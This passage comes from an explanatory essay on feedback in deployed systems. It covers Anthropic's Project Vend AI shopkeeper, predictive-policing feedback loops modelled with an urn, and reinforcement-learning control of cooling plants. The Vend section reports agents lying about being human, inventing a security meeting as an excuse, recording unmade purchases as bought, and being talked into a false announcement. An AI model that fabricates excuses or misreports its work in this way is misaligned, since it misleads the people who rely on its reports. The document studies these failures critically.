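| A customer pointed out that its $3.00 Coke Zero was free in the staff fridge next to it | Kept selling it at that price |
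| Demand for a type of citrus fruit was high | Raised the price from $2.50 to $2.95, its only such increase |
| An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount | Announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days |

The discount was a serious mistake because a $3.00 drink that costs the shop $2.25 makes no profit after 25% off. The agent agreed with the employee's point, but its change of mind did not last. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent relied on notes. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties. The company also suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests.

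The agent lost the most money on tungsten cubes. An employee jokingly asked for one, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It also briefly claimed to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it eventually said this had been an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting with security staff that never took place.

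The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research the cost and delivery time before quoting either. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Because the checks were part of the shop's procedures, the agent did not have to remember the lesson of the earlier losses.

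Adding a second agent as chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The new agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the new agent.

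Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools over the same period, and employees also grew tired of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered most. Running two similar shops, one with the compulsory checks and one without, would have shown the effect of the checks more clearly.

The agents also remained gullible. One employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper then announced that a different employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

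Andon Labs has since opened a shop and a café run by agents. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says he doesn't think people could run the vending machine much better than the agent does. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked another of the company's agents to buy supplies for a conference, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before.

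At the café, the agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the agent then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

### Feedback in predictive policing

The shop's accounts recorded its losses regardless of what the agent believed. Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. It may lack such an independent check, because the crimes officers record on patrol influence where later patrols go.

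Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this using drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor. Two groups of neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that rates of drug use were fairly even. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people. They then added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm would have sent patrols, and fed the new records back in. The algorithm predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the places it was already targeting.

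The feedback loop needs only the places and times of recorded crimes, so it can occur even if PredPol's algorithm uses no data on race, as the company has said in its defence (The Markup, 2021). HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) adds that even representative records would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed patrols.

This evidence comes from simulations using real records. Police did not act on these predictions, and the extra 20% was an assumption. Field trials can study what happens to real arrests, and *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) used a randomised one. But according to The Markup, there have been few independent studies because the companies have not released their raw data.

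#### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the loop mathematically. In its model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day, the system draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the system adds another ball of the same colour.

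Suppose a visit to either district finds a crime 10% of the time. Each district should then get half the patrols, but the urn has no tendency towards that split. If it starts with r red and b black balls, the long-run share of red is a random draw from a Beta(r, b) distribution. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one district ends up with at least 80% of the patrols. With 60 red and 40 black, A's share will probably settle near 60%, making the old imbalance in the records permanent.

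Now suppose that the rate in B is 11%. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, the next ball to be added is black with probability

0.11n_B / (0.10n_A + 0.11n_B).

The chance that the next ball added is black is 52.4% when half the balls are black, 62.3% when 60% are, and 90.8% when 90% are. This chance is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

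If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore chance, B's share would take about 37 years to reach 60% and billions of years to reach 90%. In districts this similar, lucky early finds and old imbalances matter much more than the drift. It is faster when the rates differ more or old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed each ball with a 1% chance per round. The urn ended up sending all the patrols to the first district, which should have had 56.7% of them.

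Reports from residents reduce the problem because they can come from places without patrols. The table shows the results for the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, assuming residents report crime in proportion to its true rate.

| Records used | Long-run share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| Crimes found by patrols | 100% |
| Crimes found by patrols and residents' reports, with equal weight | 53.6% |
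| Crimes found by patrols, with the correction below | 52.4% |

The correction discards more records from the places that get more patrols. Suppose B gets 90% of the patrols. In 1,000 days, the officer finds about 99 crimes on 900 visits to B and 10 on 100 visits to A. The system discards each record from B with probability 0.9 and each record from A with probability 0.1, which leaves about 9.9 records from B and 9 from A. The ratio is now 11 to 10, the same as the ratio of crimes found per visit.

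The correction changes only the software's input, so a police department could use it without access to the program. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, it kept the predictions close to the right split, though they were still noisy. Like the weights that correct an active learner's sampling, it works only if every district has some chance of a visit. The correction also assumes that officers find crime in proportion to its true rate. If they stop people more readily in B, the corrected records will still show too much crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work without this assumption.

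### Control of cooling plants

Reinforcement learning has worked well in occupied buildings when people set strict limits on what it could do. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used it to run the plants that chill water for air conditioning at two sites. One was a university campus, and the other was a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The goal was to use less energy. Every five minutes, the system went through four steps:

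1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and pump flow, that obeyed 59 fixed rules.
2. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and how it would affect sensor readings that had to stay within 24 limits.
3. It discarded any combination likely to break a limit, with a wider safety margin where the networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cases, it favoured promising combinations on which they disagreed, in order to learn.

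That makes about 14 experiments a day, all with settings that had passed the checks. The networks retrained daily on the new data.

The plant's original rule-based controller took over if no combination passed or if the learned system broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. The researchers and the company managing the plant could also switch the learned system off at any time, and a person then had to switch it back on.

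For three months at each site, the two controllers ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 13% less energy at the mixed-use complex and 9% less on the campus. It stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the original controller. Because both controllers faced similar conditions, this comparison is much better evidence of what caused the improvement than Project Vend's profits are.

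The original controller's records were difficult to learn from because it followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied. Networks trained on this data often made predictions that looked accurate but did not depend on the settings at all. As with the instructor who misjudged praise and criticism, a fixed rule for acting had hidden the effects of the actions. Engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and checking whether the predictions changed as expected. To address it, they chose the networks' inputs more carefully and trained only on the learned system's own data, which was more varied but only about a tenth as plentiful.

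The system also learned to correct for a badly calibrated thermometer. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply, where the limit was 45°F, so the system set the chiller to 47°F. But as with the box and the camera, the limit applied only to the main thermometer's reading. If that thermometer had read too low, the water could have become too warm without breaking the limit.

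*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. Expanding it would take a lot of work at each new site. Some of the limits on the system conflicted, which left it with no permitted action, and others ruled out settings that the original controller used safely. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable but found it very hard to list every unacceptable one in advance.
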